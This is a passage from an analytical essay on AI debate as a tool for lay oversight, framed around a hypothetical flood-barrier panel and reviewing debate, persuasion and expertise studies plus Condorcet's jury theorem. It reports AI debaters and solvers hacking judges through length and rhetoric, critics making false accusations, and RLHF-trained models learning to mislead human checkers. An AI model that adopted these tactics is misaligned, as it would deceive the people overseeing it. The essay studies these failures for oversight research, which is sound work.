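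Even the answer keys can be doubtful. The researchers who ran the science experiment wrote the statements themselves from specialist sources, and no expert in those fields checked them. One statement they counted as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A specialist could reasonably call that premature. If it is, some of the judges counted as starting with a false belief were being careful.

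The panel would have some advantages over the COVID-19 judges. Few residents have opinions about scour under foundations, whereas the judges had lived through the pandemic and had often made up their minds. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may in principle work better when people's existing beliefs are weak. A panel could also take days to decide, while the judges read only a few hundred words.

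Researchers can get somewhat closer to the real problem by using questions that experts have settled but lay people cannot follow even with the documents in front of them. They tried this in the code trial, but it failed because the models of the time could not defend a false answer convincingly. Newer models argue better, but when developers train their models to be honest, it is harder to get one that lies persuasively when asked.

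### The experts these experiments left out

The comparative argument for epistocracy depends on how lay people with help compare with experts. A full sandwiching experiment would also test experts, but Kenton and colleagues describe a simpler version that uses a list of correct answers instead. The COVID-19, science and code experiments in effect did the same. They measured how far help moved lay people towards the right answer, but not how many right answers specialists would have given, with or without the same help.

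The sandwiching experiment comes a little closer, because it compared its results with published estimates of expert scores. Even with the model's help, lay people scored 15 to 17 points lower than experts working without AI. But that help came through ordinary conversation rather than debate.

Experts might benefit less from help because they have fewer mistakes to correct. In the science experiment, judges who felt less sure at the start gained about four points more from debate than those who felt surer, though the difference could easily be chance. Of two models that started at 85%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79% after reading the debates and GPT-5.2 rose to 90%. If engineers reacted like Claude Sonnet 4, debate would narrow the gap between them and the residents partly by making the engineers worse judges. An epistocrat would then propose letting the engineers decide without debate.

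## How lay judges are misled, and whether experts resist better

Asking several residents the same question reduces random errors, such as mistakes from tiredness. It does much less to reduce systematic errors, where a question keeps leading people to the same wrong answer.

Debaters can make systematic errors more damaging by steering towards them, as they did in the experiment with handwritten digits. Suppose residents answer 99% of leaf questions correctly and always get the other 1% wrong. A debater with a false answer who ended up at a random question would win 1% of debates. But a design of several thousand pages offers many places to disagree. If the debater can steer towards any of 200 questions, and each has an independent 1% chance of being one that residents get wrong, there is an 87% chance that residents get at least one wrong. This is a worst case, since it ignores the opponent's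 attempts to steer elsewhere.

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. A debater can do this without a theory of human psychology, because training reinforces whatever wins. If judges tend to favour a certain style, the debater will drift towards it.

Human debaters can mislead judges too. According to UK AISI, dishonest debaters in early trials at OpenAI could win by using ambiguous language. The researchers responded with an early form of cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument will develop, so it can't pick whichever meaning of a word later proves convenient. Nobody can copy a human debater this way, and later experiments with people, such as the 2023 study of debates about stories, left cross-examination out.

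### Manipulated debates about detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much rhetoric can sway a judge when an opponent can answer it. They used four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. After six turns, the judge, who had not read the story, decided who was guilty. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

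The researchers prepared 68 debates. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative technique. The techniques were anchoring the judge on early information, logical fallacies, needless jargon and excessive length. The side accusing the real culprit used the technique in half of these 16 debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. This let the researchers separate a technique's persuasive effect from the effect of the accusation being true.

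On average, manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, because only about 75 people judged debates with each technique.

| Who used manipulation | Judges | Chose the first speaker's suspect |
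|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |

The figure of 8.6 is half the difference between the top two rows, but the bottom row makes it harder to interpret. Compared with the ordinary debates, only second speakers gained from manipulation. This could be chance, because each story had just one ordinary debate and few people judged it. But it leaves some doubt about how much a debater gains by adding manipulation to an otherwise ordinary case.

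Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on AI models. They showed each debate to six models and kept it only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulative side and none the other way. Typical manipulative rhetoric might sway judges less. But a debater in training would also keep the tactics that worked, and it would learn from the judges it had to persuade. Selection by AI models could therefore understate how well a trained debater would manipulate people.

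Even in the ordinary debates, only about 51% of judges named the real culprit, which is close to guessing. People who cannot tell which side is right may be easier to move, so the shift might be smaller for a flood panel that can check the documents. One story, in which a necklace disappears at a party, hints at this. Heel marks in the carpet point to a guest in high heels, while another guest, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Of the judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. But judges who had already picked the right guest would naturally mention the heel marks, and in another story those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

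It is unclear whether warning judges about manipulation would help, since people who learn to distrust slick arguments may end up rejecting true ones. About 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulative side, and they chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%). But they were no better at finding the culprit, because the manipulative side was right half the time. Nearly half of the judges who read an ordinary debate also thought they had noticed bias in it.

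### Many claims, quickly made

A larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured how persuasive AI is when nobody argues against it. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after.

A conversation with AI moved people about 14 points towards the position it argued for, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. World-championship debaters moved them about six points less, although they had prepared in advance and could win £1,000 prizes. Coaching, which included practice against the AI, cut the gap to about four points. In a separate test, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21p and professional fundraisers by 7p.

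The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12, and coached debaters could match it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what they had heard was inaccurate.

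In a debate, an opponent could supply the scrutiny that these participants lacked. The opponent needs to refute only one of the 37 claims, so making more claims should give a dishonest debater more ways to lose. That works if the judge can recognise a successful refutation, but a judge who can't will treat it as just another claim.

Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A panel voting on the afternoon of the debate would decide before the effect had time to fade. The city could hold the vote a few weeks later, but the study did not measure how much persuasion fades in that time, and residents might forget good arguments as quickly as bad ones.

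### Training against a weak judge

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used AI judges to study whether debaters would learn such techniques by themselves. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which resembles RLHF except that an AI model does the rating. The researchers trained a Google Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using as the reward the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge that did not change during training.

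When the solver worked alone, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The researchers then trained a critic alongside it and rewarded the critic for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers themselves gave 77.3%, so debate recovered a little under half of the difference between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

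The critic also hacked the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to make false accusations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply repaired much of the damage.

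Instructions to be honest had little effect. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both ended up equally adversarial because both earned the same reward for winning. In another test, a critic rewarded only for persuading the judge of the truth learned slowly. A city therefore could not rely on an AI builder's promise that the debaters were told to be fair, and would need to know what they were rewarded for.

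These judges were AI models, and the problems had answers that a computer could check, so the results don't show how quickly a debater would learn to exploit residents. There is some evidence from human judges in the simpler case without an opponent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that after a model was trained on human feedback, people with limited time accepted its wrong answers more often. The rate rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and by 18 on programming tasks, where the people checking the answers knew how to code.

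Google DeepMind's post on the newer work, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describes a future in which people write the rules of debate and audit the results while AI models judge individual outputs. Lay people could not be hacked in that arrangement because they would not be judging, but the outcome would depend on an AI judge that could be hacked.

Length limits countered the sheer volume of argument in both the persuasion study and the training study. A city could easily adopt them, and the experiment on unfamiliar science already limited each turn to 100 words. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. An honest engineer would have the same trouble explaining a difficult point about scour.

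### Allowing for mistakes that nobody can locate

Rules against particular tricks help only with tricks that somebody has noticed. In a post for UK AISI in May 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to account for tricks nobody has noticed. He assumes that people answer at most some fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones.

As before, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may now mark up to a fraction ε of the questions in advance. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument holds under the worst possible placement of the errors, so it also holds under the real errors, wherever they are. Irving says that if both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when she had an argument this robust.

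Suppose there are 1,000 possible leaf questions about the barrier, all equally likely to come up, and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. If Alice's claim that the ground is firm depends on a single borehole, he overrules the answer about that borehole and wins. If she has 30 boreholes and any 15 would be enough, he can overrule the answers about ten of them and she still has 20.

Bob could not write such a list for every question that might arise. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question separately. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions would show whether it objects too often. Irving admits that the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance.

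How often residents are wrong also depends on which questions they are asked. Irving contrasts the questions people normally meet with those that trained debaters steer them to. Residents might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they meet in ordinary life but nearly all of those in a debate, if the debaters have learned to end every dispute inside that 1%. A low error rate on a general test is therefore weak evidence that residents would judge debates well. Researchers can at least run the trained debaters to see which questions they choose.

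The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that nobody could verify ε by experiment, because for many of the questions that matter there are no correct answers to compare with people's answers. He also worried that any one subject makes up such a tiny share of all possible questions that Bob could overrule everything relevant to it. Questions about this barrier, for example, are surely far less than 1% of the questions people ever meet. If the city counted only leaf questions from debates about barriers, Bob could no longer overrule them all, but the city would need to know how often residents get those questions wrong.

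Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes find better answers. If researchers know which questions to sample, he said, they can compare these with people's ordinary answers to get some idea of ε, the allowance for error. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this second option was not very good. It finds the largest ε that still allows useful progress, which may be too small to cover people's mistakes.

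Even where lay people do the judging, his better option needs experts to check a sample of the residents' answers. It works only if the experts don't make the same mistakes as the residents.

### Whether expertise protects a judge

An epistocrat could argue that if debaters can manipulate lay judges, the city should use judges who are harder to manipulate. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks, among five in human supervision of AI. Training as an engineer helps someone check an engineering claim, but it may not stop the order of the speeches or the length of an argument from influencing them.

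Professionals are quite susceptible to anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by the first number or idea one meets. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and business students visit a house and value it after seeing either a high or a low asking price. For every extra $1,000 on the asking price, the agents' valuations rose by about $410 and the students' by about $480. The agents were only slightly more resistant than the students, even though they were working in their own field.

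In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges and found them about as prone as other people to anchoring and hindsight bias. In the anchoring test, some of the judges read that a defendant had asked the court to dismiss a serious injury claim because it was worth less than $75,000. The request had no merit, but these judges would have awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among the others. The judges did better than other groups at ignoring the way a choice was framed, and on a problem that required them to take account of base rates.

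Experts do considerably better when the trick depends on the content of their subject. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant remarks about the brain to explanations of psychological findings. The remarks made bad explanations more satisfying to lay people and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts. These remarks resemble the jargon in the detective debates, and the result suggests that needless talk of sediment transport would impress an engineer less than a resident.

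That protection may not extend to other fields. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked people with postgraduate degrees to rate research summaries. Adding a meaningless equation raised the ratings from people trained in the humanities, social science and several other fields, but not from those trained in mathematics, science or technology. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found that protection against political bias was similarly limited. Judges with different cultural outlooks mostly agreed on how to read a disputed law, while members of the public with the same outlooks were divided. But the judges were also divided on the risks of climate change.

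General experience seems to help less. Participants in the detective study who had judged debates before, or who said they knew the technique used, followed the manipulative side about as often as anyone else. Their experience was self-reported, so this is weak evidence about professional judges. In the persuasion study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about an issue, but it fell only from 7.0 points to 5.4.

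None of these studies had experts and lay people judge the same AI debate. Together, they suggest that specialists resist tricks that depend on their own subject but are not much better than other people at resisting the influence of order, length and first impressions. The barrier involves many subjects, and a hydraulic engineer is a specialist on the gates but a well-educated outsider on the marsh and the city's finances. So the evidence is stronger for sending a technical leaf question to the right specialist than for giving a committee of engineers the whole decision.

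Manipulation could strengthen the case for epistocracy even if experts resist it no better than lay people do. In the earlier example, AI help brought residents to an accuracy of 0.70 and engineers to 0.85, and the city required 0.65. Suppose manipulation lowers each group's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, as it might if the false side always used it and the honest side never did. Residents would fall to about 0.61 and engineers to about 0.76. The gap between them would be unchanged, so the comparative version of the argument would be no stronger. But the threshold version would now exclude residents, because only the engineers would still meet the city's requirement.

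The city could try to recover those points with rules that limit the length of turns, require each debate to be held in both orders and require plain language. If experts share most of the weaknesses, a committee of engineers would need the same rules. The engineers might be harder to persuade of that, because the estate agents in the 1987 study were less willing than the students to admit that the asking price had influenced them.

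## Whether an aided judge understands or merely defers

Suppose two members of the flood panel correctly decide that gate 4 will close in time. One found the closing time in the motor tests and compared it with how much warning the city gets before a storm. The other relied on an AI system's claim that the gate would close in time. They get the same accuracy score, but only the first member would have had much chance of noticing if the system had been wrong.

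A correct verdict is evidence of the judge's own competence only if the judge would probably have decided differently had the tool been wrong. Checking a step usually satisfies this condition, even though every check rests on some trust. The first resident trusted the people who timed the motors, but she compared the two figures, and a slower gate would have changed her answer.

Deferring can also be sensible. A resident who always follows a system that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time, which may be better than anyone could do alone. But that resident's approval doesn't protect the city from the 5% of answers that are wrong, and catching those is a large part of an overseer's job.

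### The novice and the two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a harder case, in which a novice must choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other, without time to become an expert. The flood panel is in this position whenever it judges a debate.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use. Most of them do not help the panel choose between debaters when one model plays both sides.

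| Kind of evidence | Does it favour one copy of a model over another? |
|---|---|
| The arguments each side gives | It can, and a debate supplies plenty of them |
| Agreement from other experts | Only if the city consults someone else |
| Appraisals by third parties, including credentials | No, both copies have the same ones |
| Interests and biases | No, both gain by winning |
| Past track record | No, both have the same record |

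Developers match the debaters to keep the contest fair, but this removes most of the differences a novice would normally look for, so the panel has to rely almost entirely on the arguments.

Goldman says a novice can learn from an argument by direct justification, that is, by accepting its premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. This is difficult when the premises are esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. Debate is meant to avoid this difficulty by narrowing the dispute to a leaf question that a resident can answer.

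In indirect justification, the novice judges the speakers by how they perform. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more and so is more likely to be right. But two copies of one model know the same things, so if one performs better, the most likely explanations are that the truth is easier to defend, as Irving and colleagues claim, or that its side happened to suit the audience. Performance is therefore good evidence only where their claim holds.

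Goldman also warns against trusting quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it. Training a model on judges' verdicts creates a similar incentive to sound convincing.

### When agreement adds nothing

The city could ask a third AI system which debater is right. Goldman shows that the third system's agreement with a debater is worthless as evidence if it would agree just as often when that debater is wrong. He calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. It doesn't have to agree every time. If it agrees with 80% of the debater's true claims and 80% of the false ones, its agreement doesn't change the odds that a claim is true.

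In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that the principle behind this argument is not generally true and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for doubt is that followers may have chosen their leader well, in which case even unquestioning agreement gives an outsider some evidence about the leader. This reason seems less relevant to copies of a model, which have not chosen what to copy.

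In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) proposes consulting several models trained on different data and treating disagreement between them as a warning. This should help if the models' errors differ enough. But in the trial by Shi and colleagues, the two companies' models tended to get the same questions wrong, so a second model would have been only a partial check.

Špecián also thinks AI advisers have one advantage over human ones, because they have no careers to protect and no industry paying them. Goldman cites evidence that such payments matter. In a study of published research on new cancer drugs, 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But Špecián adds that a model may carry its maker's values into its advice. Two copies of the model would share those values, so a debate between them might never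 bring the values up.

A track record cannot distinguish the copies either, but it can show how often debates about barriers end in the right verdict. Goldman explains how a novice could judge such a record. Today only an expert can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Residents can likewise see whether a barrier kept the water out. But a barrier built for a once-in-a-thousand-years storm may stand for a century without facing one.

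### Judging scientists without judging the science

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman about what ordinary people can do. She argues that someone with a high-school education and web access can judge whether scientists are expert, honest and responsive to criticism, and then look for a consensus among those who are. She tried this on climate change, starting from Wikipedia, and soon found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

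One of her signs of untrustworthiness is what she calls dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. In her example, a person who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the denier says again that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

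An AI debater would rarely fail this test, because a language model can keep producing replies that have the form of an answer. Anderson points out that the denier could have passed it by saying, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles. The panel would therefore have to check whether the answer is true, for instance by looking up what kind of animal the fossil was. Some of Anderson's other signs apply better to AI debaters. Residents with access to the documents can catch a debater that quotes a report out of context or picks only the favourable figures.

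Her explanation of why many Americans doubted climate science suggests a weakness in debate. She blames news reports that gave both sides space even when one had a weak case. In one analysis, nearly 60% of climate articles in two leading American newspapers suggested uncertainty about whether the climate was changing or why, compared with 9% in New Zealand and Finnish newspapers. A debate where the organisers assign the sides also makes every question look evenly disputed. The city could reduce this problem by telling the panel how each system answered before it was assigned a side, or by letting the debaters choose the same answer.

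Anderson accepts that people who can judge experts well often do not. In one study she reports, participants judged whether authors with strong academic credentials were trustworthy experts. When the authors warned of high risks from climate change, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them as experts, but only 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the authors said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%. Many participants apparently judged the experts by whether they agreed with their conclusions.

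Using her criteria may also take some expertise. A resident can look up an engineer's degree and publications but may not know whether a specialist in steel gates counts as an expert on scour.

### How often judges follow a wrong adviser

Goldman's point about agreement suggests a test for the judge. In cases where an adviser contradicts the judge's first answer, researchers can compare how often the judge switches when the adviser is right with how often the judge switches when the adviser is wrong. The difference between the two rates shows how well the judge distinguishes good advice from bad.

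A judge who always switches scores zero (100 − 100), as does one who never switches. A judge who accepts all the good advice and rejects all the bad scores 100. Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish these judges, since someone who copies an excellent adviser is very accurate but still scores zero.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* has the necessary data from its COVID-19 sessions with a single adviser. The number of sessions is in brackets.

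| The adviser | Judge ended on the adviser's side when it was right | When it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the judge's first answer | 74.7% (83) | 50.7% (140) | 24.0 points |
| Agreed with the judge's first answer | 89.6% (135) | 81.1% (90) | 8.5 points |

The judges switched more often when the adviser was right, so they were not simply deferring. But a wrong adviser still talked them out of a right answer about half the time. If the city had thought the adviser was as likely to be right as wrong, seeing one of these judges switch should have raised its estimate that the adviser was right only to about 60%. The judges were also poor at noticing when they and the adviser agreed on a wrong answer.

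A positive score does not guarantee that advice helps. In the 223 sessions in which the adviser contradicted the judge, the judge switched to the right answer 62 times and away from it 71 times. Losses outnumbered gains because the judge had started out right in 140 of these sessions. At these switching rates, advice improves accuracy only if the adviser is right in at least 40% of disagreements, and this one was right in 37%. A real assistant that usually tells the truth would easily exceed 40%, so its users would become more accurate without getting any better at spotting its mistakes.

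The 24 points may also overstate how well the judges examined the advice. Whenever the adviser was right to contradict them, the judges had started out wrong, and people who are wrong are often less confident. They may therefore have given way more easily, whatever the adviser said. A better test would compare judges who began with equal confidence. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 36 points if the sessions are treated as independent, which they were not quite.

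A debate has no single adviser to follow, but we can apply the same idea by comparing how often judges give up wrong answers and right ones. People with mainstream beliefs corrected about 43% of their wrong answers after a debate and 42% after hearing one adviser. They abandoned 13% of their right answers after a debate and 36% after one adviser. Debate therefore helped this group keep right answers but was no better at correcting wrong ones. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference between the methods.

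### Answering what one knows and copying the rest

A person can score well on the adviser test without evaluating any argument. *Confirmation bias*, from Modulo Research and its collaborators, describes the strategy of answering the questions one knows and deferring to the model on the rest. The researchers think this strategy may partly explain the success of the sandwiching experiment on exam questions.

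In transcripts from that experiment, people who talked to the model less were right more often, and they did best when they did not talk to it at all. As a rough calculation, suppose participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest. They would score 57%, as people did alone. If they copied the model instead of guessing, and it was right on 56% of the questions they did not know, they would score 75%, as people did with its help.

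This strategy gets less useful as models improve, because there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model cannot. It also leaves nobody checking the hardest questions. But it does not explain the other half of the sandwiching experiment, where people had no time to read the stories and still did better with the model than they or the model did alone. The transcripts from that task showed no link between shorter conversations and better answers. Researchers could control for the strategy by running the adviser test only on questions that judges cannot answer unaided.

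The Modulo team did something similar in its main experiment, hiring 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and half of them also had the model's suggestions about what to check.

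The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. After their research, participants answered 74% correctly without the suggestions and 73% with them. Copying the model's answers would have given them about the same accuracy without the 16 hours of work.

Participants moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so the research was of some use. But even when the model was wrong, their average confidence in its answer rose after they researched it. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. In law or surgery, a beginner who finds no contradiction in 20 minutes may not know where to look. Experts judged that only 39% of the model's suggestions on questions it got wrong would have pointed a beginner towards the right answer.

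The experiment did not include a full debate, in which an opponent would have had a reason to find the contradiction. An earlier study by the same team, with 192 people and a weaker model that was right 75% of the time, came slightly closer. People who talked to the model scored 69%, and those who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%, which was still no better than the model.

### AI judges that stopped checking

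Researchers can study checking more closely in experiments with AI judges, because they can read a model's written reasoning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming problems and logic puzzles. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters had no secret facts to reveal.

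In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when they heard only from the model that gave the answer. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The scores combine how well judges recognised right answers and wrong ones, and most of the improvement came from recognising wrong answers.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to verify. In the successful pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two pairings, judges did this much less once a critic had spoken. One judge's rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%, and it mostly summarised the two sides' claims.

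The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and Elasky and colleagues warn against drawing general laws from five pairings. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, so careful checking might not have helped much. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. Copying the critic would have produced the same result, and only the written reasoning suggests that the judge did more.

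Still, a city could check both conditions before relying on a debate. It could test whether the critic finds errors that residents miss, and then ask residents to show what they looked up or calculated before they voted. It might also save residents some reading by showing them only the critic's opening statement, since these AI judges got all the benefit from that.

### The doctor and the scanner

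Perhaps it is a mistake to separate the judge from the tool. A doctor who finds a tumour on a scan could not have seen it without the scanner, and probably could not explain the mathematics that turned the signals into a picture. Yet hardly anyone would attribute the competence to the scanner instead of the doctor. Goldman's definition of an expert allows for someone who answers new questions by using "some external apparatus or data-banks".

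In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to remember. They argue that a museum's address in his notebook is one of his beliefs, just as a remembered address would be. If a notebook can be part of someone's memory, a debate could perhaps be part of a resident's judgment.

But Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he automatically accepts what he finds in it, and an overseer of AI should not do that. Otto also wrote the notebook himself. The doctor is a better model for the panel, because doctors know that a metal implant can distort a scan, and they can order a biopsy when the scan does not fit the symptoms. A passer-by reading out the scanner's report could not check it in these ways. Unlike a debating AI, though, the scanner has not been trained to produce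 whatever its users find convincing.

The case for shared competence is therefore good when the person contributes something the tool lacks. One way to test this is to compare the pair with the tool alone. People using the model beat the model alone in the sandwiching experiment but not in the Modulo study. A panel that scored slightly lower than the AI overall might still be worth having, though, if it caught the rare error that would flood a district.

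### What the competence principle requires

If competence can belong to the pair, Brennan's competence principle does not rule out a panel that is reliable with its tools. In the earlier example, residents with AI help had an accuracy of 0.70 and the city required 0.65, so they would pass however they reached their answers. But if they reached 0.70 by copying the AI, the city could get the same accuracy without them. The principle would still not exclude the residents, but it would give the city no reason to include them. Their claim to decide would have to rest on something else, such as equality.

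If competence has to be the judge's own, help adds less to it. The panel would be competent to decide whether a gate closes in 40 seconds, because its members can read the table, but not whether a laboratory tank resembles the estuary. This stricter view is also a problem for epistocrats, because engineers rely on software they have not checked and on geologists whose work they could not repeat. If no judgment that relies on trust were competent, a committee of engineers would not be competent to approve the barrier either.

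Brennan's jury example suggests a more reasonable standard. Jurors often rely on experts, such as analysts who compare DNA samples. A defendant has no obvious complaint if the jurors had good reason to trust the analyst and paid attention when the defence questioned the result, but he does if they convicted him because the analyst sounded clever. On this reading, the competence principle allows people to defer to an expert only if their reason for doing so would have been missing or weaker had the expert been unreliable.

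For the flood panel, a good record in honest tests on similar barriers would be such a reason, while a debater's confident manner would not. A barrier of a completely new design would have no such record, so the residents would have to check more of the argument themselves. Where they could not, they would have little basis for approving the barrier. Engineers who could not follow the design would be in the same position.

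## Whether many lay judges do better than one

A flood panel would vote, and a group of people can be right more often than any of its members. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when this happens. His jury theorem covers a group that votes by majority between two answers, one of them correct. It has three conditions:

- Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.
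- Voters make their mistakes independently.
- Everyone votes for the answer they believe is correct, and not to please a neighbour or repay a favour.

If all three hold, the group's accuracy rises toward 100% as it grows. For example, if three voters are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

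In a large group, a small change in each voter's accuracy can greatly change how often the majority is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a science experiment in which people judging alone were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A majority of 101 independent voters would be right about 4% of the time at the first accuracy and about 94% at the second.

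These are illustrations, not forecasts, because the 41.3% partly reflects how the researchers balanced their sample and the 57.6% has a wide confidence interval, from about 47% to about 67%. A majority of 101 voters would be right only 27% of the time at the low end of that interval and almost always at the high end.

### When everyone watches the same debate

The larger problem is that the judges' errors may not be independent. If the whole panel watches one debate and the dishonest side argues well, many members will make the same mistake.

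Suppose that debate works in 80% of cases, and each resident who watches is then right 62% of the time. In the other 20% it misleads them, and each is right only 40% of the time. Residents are still right 57.6% of the time on average (0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 40), but their majority vote is right much less often than Condorcet's theorem predicts.

| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one shared debate |
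|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 11 | 70% | 69% |
| 25 | 78% | 74% |
| 101 | 94% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

When everyone judges the same debate, accuracy levels off at 80%, because the debate steers people toward the right answer 80% of the time. A group of 101 people is almost certain to choose correctly in those cases and wrongly in the other 20%. Adding another 900 people makes the group's choice more certain in both cases but does not change how often the debate misleads them.

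The same thing happens if the question itself is misleading, for instance because most people share a misconception about it. The 57.6% is an average over many questions, and some surely misled people more than others, so the theorem's 94% is too optimistic even if no debate goes wrong.

The city could reduce the problem by holding several debates. If it divided 105 residents into five groups of 21, gave each group its own debate and counted all the votes together, the majority would be right about 89% of the time. This assumes that each debate misleads independently of the others. Five debates between copies of one model might all omit the same fact. Using models from different companies would be better, though they also tend to share some errors.

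The number of judges also affects the comparison between residents and engineers. In the earlier example with AI help, a resident was right 70% of the time and an engineer 85%. If errors are independent, a majority of seven residents is right 87% of the time and beats a single engineer. But a majority of seven engineers would be right almost 99% of the time, and the city would need about 30 residents to match them. A port city has far more residents than that, so under Condorcet's conditions numbers could make up for the gap that the comparative argument for epistocracy depends on.

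This advantage disappears when judges make the same errors. If misleading debates limit the residents to 80% accuracy, no number of them can match one engineer who is right 85% of the time. If the same debates also mislead the engineers, their accuracy is limited too. If different debates mislead the two groups, the city has a reason to put both on the panel.

### Groups that read an AI debate

Earlier debate experiments usually gave each debate a single judge. Carro and colleagues also examined groups. After collecting individual answers from 216 judges, they sorted the judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out what each group would have decided by vote.

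They counted the votes in two ways. In simple voting, the answer with two votes wins. In confidence-weighted voting, a more confident judge's vote counts for more, so one person who is 95% confident can outweigh two who are 40% confident.

| | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after |
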